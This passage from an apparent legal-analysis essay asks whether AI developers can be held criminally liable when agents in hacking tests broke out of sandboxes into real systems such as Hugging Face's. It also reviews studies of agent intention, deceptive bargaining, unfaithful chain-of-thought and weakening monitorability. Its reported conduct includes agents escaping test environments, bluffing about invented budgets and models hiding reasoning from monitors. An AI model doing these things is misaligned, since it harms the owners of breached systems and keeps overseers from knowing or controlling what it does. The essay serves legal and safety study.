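Ohm's employee and Uthmeier's human chatbot are both hypothetical, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody who works for the company had the required state of mind. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that "the fact that an AI agent may intentionally be doing something" would be hard to attribute to its developer.

One possible answer is that the staff intended a break-in of some kind. *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* (mortoray, 2026), a programmer's blog post, argues that the intent to hack one system carries over when the hacker ends up in another. The UK Act allows something like this, since the intention need not concern any particular computer, but the access that the person intends must itself be unauthorised. Anthropic's staff intended Claude to break into a practice machine that Irregular had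 built for the purpose, so they had no guilty intention to carry over.

OpenAI's staff had more warning. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation, closed the gaps it had found, and let the tests resume. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July investigation did not know about the agents' improvised communications or grasp their significance. If so, no single person may have known all the relevant facts, and some courts refuse to combine what different employees knew.

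Even the staff who saw the alert knew only that agents were moving around OpenAI's own network. To be reckless about a break-in elsewhere, they had to be aware of the risk of one. seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that a paper on the same test, ExploitGym, had appeared on 11 May with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The paper reported that GPT-5.5 had retrieved 210 of the hidden answers, but that 90 of them did not count because the model had found a way in other than the one assigned. Although cheating inside an exercise is a milder warning than attacking an outside system, the result makes it harder for OpenAI to call what happened "unexpected".

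Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know. He thinks that after "a second or third or fourth", a repetition is at least knowing.

Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. An engineer who starts a single run can reasonably expect no break-in. A company that repeated all the runs without repairing the connection should expect six more, and the chance of none would be about one in 400 if the runs were independent. (They were not quite independent, since four of the six attacked the same company.) Under the Code's definition, the company repeating the runs would come close to knowing that a model will enter somebody's system, even though it could not predict whose.

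Kajunju's argument is therefore strong against a company that changes nothing, but weaker against one that isolates its tests and whose agent then breaks into a real system by some new route, because that company has misjudged a risk it tried to remove. Knowledge may also not be enough under an American statute whose drafters chose "intentionally" over "knowingly".

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health website around September. If that date is right, OpenAI's conduct is harder to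 defend than Anthropic's, because its managers already knew what their agents could do when the break-in happened.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change what it does. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns as it runs follows rules that the manufacturer did not write and the operator cannot predict, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

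mortoray accuses the AI companies of hiding behind this argument. Anthropic at least says that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though that is a statement about engineering and not an admission of liability. (California law already bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused harm autonomously.)

The usual reply to Matthias is to hold people responsible for an earlier decision. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face, but somebody decided to restart the tests, with reduced safeguards, after agents had reached the internet. To be reckless in making that decision, a person needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who puts no lock on the cage. The owner is responsible for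 a mauling even without intending it or knowing who the victim will be.

Under the Code, the risk must also be unjustifiable. Testing dangerous models before their release is valuable, and a developer could reasonably accept some risk to do it. But an unchecked internet connection added nothing to Anthropic's tests, which were supposed to run without one. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem. This argument is weaker when internet access is part of the test. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute would have to argue that what it learned from giving the model access justified the risk.

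This answers Matthias better on moral responsibility than on criminal liability. Recklessness is a crime only where an offence covers the risk the person took, and the hacking statutes do not cover recklessly releasing a system that hacks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies this as a possible gap in the UK Act. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Such a statute would be easier to find if an agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, because manslaughter does not require anyone to have intended the access.

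### Wilful blindness

A prosecutor who cannot prove knowledge may try to prove wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided knowing. The leading American definition comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, using one bought abroad because it carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents and did not tell him that the design was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so running a known risk is not enough.

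A human tester with Mythos 5's record would probably not meet the first part of the test for wilful blindness, which requires belief in a high probability that the target was real. When asked for that probability in one of Anthropic's later trials, the model gave a figure of 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when pressed. A tester who honestly gave those figures would not have believed the probability was high. Her failure to run any systematic check after reaching the internet would show carelessness, but it would show wilful blindness only if she had avoided the check because she expected to find that the target was real.

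The same applies to the companies. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have read the test records more thoroughly, but a company that skips this work to save time has not taken a deliberate step to stay ignorant. A manager who heard about the Hugging Face attack, suspected something similar at their own company, and told staff not to check the old records would have taken such a step. Anthropic did check its old records, and eventually extended its search to about 481 million of them. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a criminal trial, a great deal would depend on whether OpenAI ignored those signs or missed them.

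### What prosecutors and governments had done by December 2026

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law, but Mills found no criminal charges by mid-October, and none have become public since. Federal officials have shown little interest in bringing any. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which excludes every company that has reported an incident. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators", Mills reports.

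Civil claims have moved faster. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group seeks a court order keeping the company's agents out of other people's systems, but no money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and Pennsylvania's has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from it.

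California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", in the sense that it knew it was developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That should be much easier to prove than knowledge of a break-in, because OpenAI itself has said that it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

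## Experiments that look for signs of intention in AI agents

When Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number during a hacking test, it looked for money to buy one. This looked purposeful, but the incident was a poor experiment because nobody had chosen the conditions in advance. *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper by Gervais and Nay published in May 2026, reports two experiments that test for such behaviour and discusses how courts should interpret the results.

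They start from their view that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and add that its purpose differs by field. In contract law it separates binding promises from social talk, and in criminal law it sorts people by how much blame they deserve. In tort it brings wider liability and fewer defences, partly because deliberate conduct signals a different kind of risk. If that is right, a court has to decide whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the rule it is applying, not whether the agent "really" has intentions. The answer could be yes in a tort case and no in a criminal one.

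Gervais and Nay propose five factors for making that decision: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a law firm commentary, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) recommend using the list to organise claims and defences but note that it is not yet a recognised legal test.

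The experiments concern the first two factors, which are the only ones that describe anything like an intention. When nobody can explain a medical program or its patients are children, there is more reason to make it easier for a victim to win, but the program is no more purposeful. Including these factors is consistent with treating intent as a tool. However, a court could find an agent's conduct "intentional" on all five factors without finding that the agent was aiming at anything.

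### Fifty attempts to build a server

In one experiment, an agent had to build a server that answered requests from other programs and checked who was sending them. During the task, the test environment introduced up to four kinds of fault: missing software, files the agent lacked permission to use, a network port occupied by another program, and a settings file that became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of the faults varied randomly over 50 trials.

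The agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and often referred to earlier failures when it changed its plan. With all four faults present, it sometimes abandoned its tools, switched programming language or wrote its own cryptographic code, and it finished more often than in the trials with mild faults. Gervais and Nay suggest that it had to rethink its approach because small workarounds were no longer possible. They compare its behaviour to evidence that criminal courts use to infer purpose, such as a defendant adapting to obstacles while pursuing the same aim.

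Zero switches in 50 trials does not mean that the agent would never switch. Suppose it really does so in a fraction *p* of such trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no switch in 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true rate could therefore be almost 6%. If it were 1%, an experiment of this size would produce no switches about 60% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a switch.

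This hardly affects the argument about purpose, since somebody who sticks to a goal 94% of the time still has the goal. It matters more to a company that wants to know what its agents might do in rare cases. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests led to a break-in about once in 23,500 runs, so 50 trials would almost certainly have shown none.

A bigger limitation is that the faults obstructed the agent but gave it no other goal to pursue. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated hedge fund, where they had to maximise profit while messages and news pressed them to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, every newer model tested kept to the profit goal apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted under the pressure. Two of the models that had not drifted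 before, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, now mostly followed their predecessor, although they were still instructed to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model with a drift rate of zero in one setting can therefore behave quite differently when it takes over another agent's work.

The count also depends on how one describes the goal. In several trials that counted as giving up, the agent left behind complete code that could not run because of the faults. Gervais and Nay compare this to a criminal attempt that outside circumstances prevent. One could equally say that the user wanted a working server and the agent settled for a description of one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this difficulty affects every such measure. A mouse running through a maze may want this piece of cheese,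 any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals fit the same run. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Lawyers are slightly better off, because a legal rule usually names the result that matters. In Michael Coscia's trial, the jury had to decide whether he intended to cancel his orders, and did not need to identify all his other goals.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built both experiments, ran them and did the preliminary evaluation with "minimal human steering", so a program largely classified the trials. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how much AI systems can do by themselves, but it also makes the results harder to trust. The article does not name the model under test, give the completion rates, or describe anyone checking Claude Code's classifications by hand. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted the chimpanzee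 Nim's signs, other people could look at the tapes. Publishing the logs of all 50 trials would likewise let others check the classifications.

### A hundred licence negotiations

In the other experiment, Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence from opposite sides. They told one to keep costs down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or a list of tactics. The agents reached agreement in all 100 sessions, typically using fewer than half of the available rounds, and wrote terms that nobody had suggested to them. Agents also claimed to have budget limits and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

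Gervais and Nay take the perfect agreement rate as a sign of structured, strategic behaviour. It may instead result from training that favours agreement. The agents had opposing instructions, and a negotiator who pursues a client's interests sometimes has to refuse a deal. The article does not report whether any session offered terms that a sensible buyer would have refused.

The invented budget limits are more interesting to a lawyer because nobody asked for them. A court could easily find a person who shared the agent's purpose in the server case, because someone ordered the server. But a client who says "keep costs down" has not asked anyone to lie about a budget. If the seller later sues for misrepresentation, the court may find no person who intended the lie.

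The simplest explanation is that the agents were copying people. People often bluff about budgets, and language models learn from what people write. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people bargaining over the same house. In that study, o4-mini made up an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people. Some of the models playing sellers also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, which a determined bargainer would be unlikely to do.

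Later models mislead more skilfully but do not seem to gain much by it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap groceries, always with a deal available that would benefit both sides. In some trials one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated the better-informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete candour), and their average scores fell between 1.01 and 1.26. Agents also misled each other when neither knew the other's limit. In one such trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. But when only one side knew both limits, that side did worse. Opus 4.7 sellers who knew the buyer's limit got 28% of the available gains, while the buyers got 69%. These sellers sent misleading messages but also made soft opening offers and large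 concessions.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its bidding agents deceived by default, and telling them that deception was allowed made them fabricate more without winning more often. An agent that says false things whether or not they help looks more like it is imitating hard bargaining than doing it. But plenty of people bluff badly and still intend to deceive.

### Does it matter where the behaviour came from?

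The server experiment has an equally simple explanation. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, so the agent kept trying to complete one. Both explanations are probably right, but neither rules out a functional intention, because a stable disposition to pursue a goal can have any origin. An apprentice taught by a strict master never to leave a job half done still intends to finish the job. Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical about much of the research on AI scheming, but they list copying among the reasons to take the danger seriously, because models could pick up from their training text human schemes for deceiving others or gaining power, and generalise them.

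An explanation that predicts different behaviour would defeat the claim that an agent has a functional intention. Suppose an agent sticks to its task only because it tends to continue the patterns in the text it has been given. It would then look persistent while those patterns matched the right goal and go wrong when they didn't. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study using the same trading simulation as Menon and colleagues, found evidence that agents drifted partly because they matched patterns in the text more as it grew longer.

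Menon and colleagues also let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions so that it had to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its extended reasoning switched off, consistently kept pursuing profit. They might score highly for persistence on a test that only counted obstacles overcome, but they were no longer following their instructions. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 usually changed course. The GPT and Gemini models changed course reliably, so they are better described as pursuing the goal they had been given.

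*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test to separate an aim from a habit. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would no longer prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same result. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. The test identifies purpose in the Model Penal Code's sense, but it leaves out results that Bob merely knows will follow, which tort law would also call intended.

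In the negotiations, the test would be to tell the buyer's agent that the seller has already committed to its lowest price. If the agent then stops mentioning a budget limit, it was using the limit as a means of getting a better price. If it keeps mentioning the limit, it was probably just saying what buyers typically say. Nobody has reported running this test on Gervais and Nay's agents. The behavioural version assumes that the agent adapts well to changed circumstances, so a clumsy agent could fail the test despite having the aim.

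Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran something close to this test on trained bargaining agents. They rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for profit alone, and it drove harder bargains and became less honest. They then blocked the messages and let the agents exchange only prices. In trials where only the buyer knew both sides' limits, the trained buyer's advantage fell from about 22% of the available gains to about 1%. The researchers ask readers to take words such as "lying" as metaphors, but the buyer's messages had literally become a means to a lower price, even if they were based on human haggling. Trained sellers, by contrast, relied mainly on aggressive offers.

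This still leaves a gap in Gervais and Nay's comparison with criminal courts. Jurors can infer purpose when a burglar tries one window after another because they know what generally makes people do that, but they have no such knowledge about programs. If legal intent is just the disposition, as Gervais and Nay think, the gap doesn't matter, because the experiment measures the disposition directly. If a criminal statute requires something behind the behaviour, researchers have to examine that too.

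### Looking behind the behaviour

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for goal-directedness by having it find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to how well it did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model was pursuing the goal but was also drawn to keys, presumably because keys in games are usually useful.

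The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves broadly fitted the map. The experiment covers one small model on a simple task, but it provides the kind of evidence a functionalist would want, because it identifies an internal state that represents the goal and fits what the agent does next. Gervais and Nay's experiments provide no comparable evidence.

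Even behaviour can mislead, because an agent may fail through lack of skill rather than lack of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measured what each model could do on separate subtasks, then checked how fully it used those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models then available did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. By that measure, finishing a server is better evidence of an agent's ability than of how hard it was trying.

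### Scores for intentionality

*AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, April 2026) reports "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models. The scores rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. "Domain experts" scored autonomy, goal persistence, signals that invite reliance or express agreement, and how far the system departs from its prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective.

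Nay does not give the maximum score, the number of experts, the tasks they watched or how often they agreed. If the maximum is ten, a small chatbot from early 2024 already scored about three quarters of it, which suggests that the test does not distinguish purposeful systems from fluent ones very well. Anthropic uses the name Haiku for its small, cheap models and Opus for its large ones, so some of the increase may come from comparing models of different sizes. A system can also be good at getting people to rely on it without being more intentional. The upward trend is plausible, since agents have clearly become better at long tasks, but nothing in Nay's account justifies reporting the scores to a decimal place.

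Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which says it is building the legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents. AI and the Future of Law's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?* introduces him as the founder of a related law firm, Norm Law. Companies will need such services more if courts give more legal weight to what agents do. Norm Ai's *An effort toward bringing AI agents into the legal fold* lists what it means for AI to have "intention" among its laboratory's research questions. Nay's commercial interest is a reason to want a full account of the method, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

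Norm Ai's *Building the frontier of Agentic Law* reports less flattering results, with leading models reaching the same conclusion on a legal question only about 90% of the time and Opus 4.6 doing so 94% of the time. These figures also suit Norm Ai's business, which sells assurance. A lawyer arguing that Opus 4.6 had a settled intention would have to explain why it reaches a different conclusion 6% of the time.

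Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), temporal commitment (keeping at them) and coherence, then averaging the five scores. An average of 3.6 or more puts a system in the top of five levels, and each higher level calls for closer human oversight. They say that nobody has yet validated the scheme, and warn that a system might perform differently when someone is testing it.

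An average score is poorly suited to deciding legal fault, because each mental element depends on particular abilities. An agent with full marks on everything except foresight, where it scored zero, would average 3.2 and land in the second-highest level. It might have a purpose, but it could hardly have known what its actions would lead to. Less foresight also means a lower average, although an agent that can't anticipate harm may well be more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari partly avoid this problem by adjusting each dimension separately. For instance, they suggest limiting long, self-directed tasks for an agent that is persistent but lacks foresight.

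Their more useful point is that engineers choose most of these properties. A developer who gives an agent a lasting memory, lets it plan far ahead and allows it to use tools without asking permission has decided to build something that will pursue goals persistently. If anyone can make the score reliable, it is therefore evidence about the developer.

### What deployers can foresee

Gervais and Nay reach much the same conclusion. They write that the persistence and autonomy they observed "do not transfer mens rea to machines". But the results do affect how much the people who deploy an agent can claim not to have expected. A company that knows agents find ways round obstacles can't be very surprised when one gets round a safeguard. Likewise, a firm that sends an agent to negotiate should expect it to invent a budget limit, and under agency law a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations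 an agent makes within its authority.

Most of the objections to the experiments do not apply to this use of the evidence. The firm can foresee the false budget limit equally well whether the agent has a functional intention or is imitating human buyers. The word "intentional" therefore adds little here that "predictable" would not.

The evidence proves less about any particular company. Recklessness requires actual awareness of a risk, and a white paper about an unnamed model building a server shows at most what a careful company should have known about its own, different agent. Gervais and Nay reply that companies can run such stress tests themselves, and that failing to do so in high-risk settings may support an inference that they were aware of the danger. That inference would often be too generous to the prosecution, since a company may skip a test to save money without suspecting any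 danger. Results from the company's own tests would be far better evidence, because they would concern the agent in question and someone at the company would probably have read them.

Gervais and Nay would not have a court find the agent guilty of anything, and they reject Hallevy's proposal to hold programs criminally liable. They compare the agent to an animal. Dogs pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, and the law has generally made owners and keepers bear the risk without attributing a guilty mind to the dog. Unlike a dog's objectives, an agent's come from design choices that a claimant may be able to trace to particular people.

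## Proposals to infer an AI agent's mental state for legal purposes

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves because they can read statutes, unlike the dogs that Gervais and Nay compare them to. Courts would then have to decide whether an agent had broken laws that contain a mental element.

A legal person has both rights and duties. O'Keefe and colleagues use "legal actor" for anything that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own, whether or not it has any rights. Rights without duties already exist, since the law protects people in comas, and even corpses, without expecting them to obey it. Duties without rights are much rarer. The article's one historical example is enslaved people, which is included for completeness and rejected as a model. To justify the new category, O'Keefe and colleagues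 imagine a knife that can tell when someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. After a stabbing with an ordinary knife, we blame the stabber, but it would be reasonable to require this knife to retract its blade.

Under the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, developers and deployers would have to make agents that refuse to break important laws. The aim is to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when doing so serves their users. The paper's introduction explains that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard in government, where officials and the state often have immunity. In such settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

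### Two answers to the missing mind

Most crimes have a mental element, so a critic can object that an agent without mental states could never commit them. One of O'Keefe and colleagues' answers is functionalist. They suggest that an intention consists largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it, which is close to functional intention. They add that developers arguably try to create such dispositions when they train a model.

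O'Keefe and colleagues also offer a pragmatic answer, that a court should choose whichever way of inferring or imputing mental states best protects people, regardless of what is happening inside the machine. Courts already impute guilty minds to companies despite philosophers' objections. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the best policy might be to attribute no mental states to AI at all, but they doubt it.

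On the functionalist view, a developer could defend itself by showing that its agent lacked the disposition, but on the pragmatic view, a court could ignore that evidence if doing so made people safer. Ignoring the evidence may be acceptable when the result is an order to retrain the agent, but not when a person's conviction depends on it.

### What the agent was told and how it was trained

One proposed rule would treat an AI system as knowing any information that someone gave it for the task. The rule might also cover material that developers used to fine-tune the system, or that appeared often in its training data. The analogy is to the rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records.

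The rule is easy to apply, but it measures what a system could have known. Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence during its break-in that the systems were real, but its reasoning rarely reflected this. A court applying the rule would not ask whether the model used that evidence, which is the most important question in the case. Requiring that a fact appear often in training data is sensible, because Kalai and colleagues expect models to make errors on many facts that appear only once. But people also repeat falsehoods, and a system cannot know something that is false.

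O'Keefe and colleagues also treat a user's instructions as evidence of what an agent intended, because developers train models to follow instructions. Instructions are weaker evidence when the agent does something other than what its user asked, which is when its intention is most likely to be in dispute. Some of the agents that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing their old goal after receiving a new one, so their latest instructions were a poor guide to their aim. Instructions are better evidence of the intention of the person who wrote them, which a court can judge without any theory about machines.

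### Written reasoning

Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an agent writes that an action will have a certain result, a court could infer that it knew this, and perhaps that it intended the result. AI developers can already check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working.

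A model's written reasoning often does not reflect what produced its answer, although the comparison with a person's explanation assumes that it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers no to two logically opposed questions and writes a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. Other researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time.

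That figure is about omissions, so it means that a model's silence about a reason is poor evidence that the reason played no part. It does not show that models often write down incriminating reasons they never had. O'Keefe and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a footnote, advising caution about inferring innocence from the absence of guilty "thoughts". The agent that described its access to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" therefore left better evidence than Mythos 5 did by writing that it was probably in a simulation. Courts would also need results for the particular model, because research cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the ease of monitoring varied sharply between model families.

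Even an incriminating sentence in an agent's written reasoning needs checking. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method in which researchers change the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Suppose an agent rejects a nurse's job application and writes that her licence has expired. An expert could run the agent again with a valid licence, which isn't possible with a human witness. If the agent still rejects her, the licence was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one.

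Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which plants errors in models' reasoning to test their effect, links the causal role of the text to the difficulty of the task. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything has less need to leave a record of how it did so. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Without written working, models used to solve maths problems that take a strong student up to about six minutes, and can now solve some that take about 40, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report,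 that some of the decline was faster than they expected. Winter (2026), who also co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable at the expense of making them harder to scrutinise.

### Looking inside, and weighing everything together

Interpretability researchers try to connect the numbers inside a model with ideas that people understand. O'Keefe and colleagues hope this work will help show whether a model foresaw a consequence, which would correspond to knowledge, or treated it as a reason to act, which would correspond to intent. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who has challenged researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records an AI system's beliefs, desires and probabilities over time.

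Results so far are much more modest. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found a rough map and short plans inside a small model. An outside expert would also need access to the model's internals, which the developer usually controls.

Since no single source is reliable enough, O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges and juries weigh all of them together, an approach that Mihailis Diamantis has suggested for companies. They would decide whether the agent had "an objectively unreasonable attitude toward legal constraints and the rights of others". Some cases would be easy, such as an agent that repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its user. In harder cases, jurors would rely on their sense of which behaviour goes with which state of mind. The article cites Erin Sheley's objection, made about companies, that this sense is unreliable for anything that is not human.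 A test of what is "objectively unreasonable" is also partly an objective standard, so it does not fully establish the agent's actual state of mind, which a subjective rule requires.

### Ashton's definitions and a late delivery

O'Keefe and colleagues define intention only loosely. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) uses English and American criminal law to define four kinds of intent precisely enough to test.

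Suppose an AI agent driving a delivery van is behind schedule and runs red lights to arrive by noon. At each light, it estimates a 98% chance of delaying other traffic and a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting somebody.

An agent has *direct* intent if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, expects its action could cause the result, and aims at it. The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits the target still intended to hit it. Under this definition, the van directly intends to arrive by noon.

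*Means-end* intent covers anything that must happen before the agent can achieve its aim. If the van can arrive by noon only by crossing on red, it directly intends to cross on red, even if it would have taken a green light given the chance. Ashton bases this on a 1960 English case about a man who bribed a mayor and intended to corrupt a public official, even though he did it to expose corruption.

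*Oblique* intent covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain, and roughly matches knowledge in the Model Penal Code. Delaying other drivers does nothing to help the van arrive, but if 98% counts as almost certain, the van obliquely intends the delay. The side effect can be almost certain given either the action or the result the agent wants. In Ashton's example, someone plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Say the bomber thinks it has a 10% chance of exploding:

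P(deaths | bomb planted) = 0.1, but P(deaths | plane destroyed) ≈ 1

The bomber needs the plane destroyed to claim the money, so they obliquely intend the deaths, although they expect the bomb to fail.

*Ulterior* intent concerns future conduct. If the van's software will make it run red lights whenever it is late, the van has this intent before it leaves the depot. Ashton says that deploying a program with an ulterior intent to commit a crime might already be a crime under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act. That seems to stretch the Act, which requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory".

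A collision with a one in 1,000 chance of happening is not almost certain, so it looks like a matter for recklessness. But the same software may drive a whole fleet. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision in *n* crossings is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% after 1,000 crossings and about 99% after 4,600. Whether a collision is almost certain therefore depends on whether a court considers one crossing or everything the software does. Ashton observes that automation can turn a tiny chance into a large one, but the definitions do not settle which of these a court should consider.

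The definition of direct intent is also flawed. An agent counts as aiming at a result if it had another option that it thought less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this on the grounds that courts infer aims from choices, as when somebody fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But stopping at the light would also have made a collision less likely, so the clause, read literally, means that the van directly intends to hit somebody. The definition then no longer distinguishes intention from recklessness.

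The test proposed by Ward and colleagues avoids this problem. If the van were guaranteed to arrive by noon even after stopping at the lights, the agent would no longer prefer to run them, so it intends to arrive on time. If somebody were going to be hit whatever the agent did, it would still run the lights, so it does not intend the collision. The test excludes side effects, even certain ones, so a court would still need Ashton's definition of oblique intent for the delayed traffic.

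### Systems that make no predictions

Ashton's definitions rely on the agent's own estimates, which some software doesn't make. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, without learning what the action will lead to. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such systems can still have intentions. They point out that people act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. If the van's software was rewarded for punctuality, and training made it more likely to cross on red because that earned more reward, then it plausibly crosses in order to be punctual.

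Ashton and Franklin concede that it seems contradictory to say a system intends results when it cannot predict what its actions will cause. They propose judging the system together with the environment in which it learned, because crossing on red led to arriving early in that environment.

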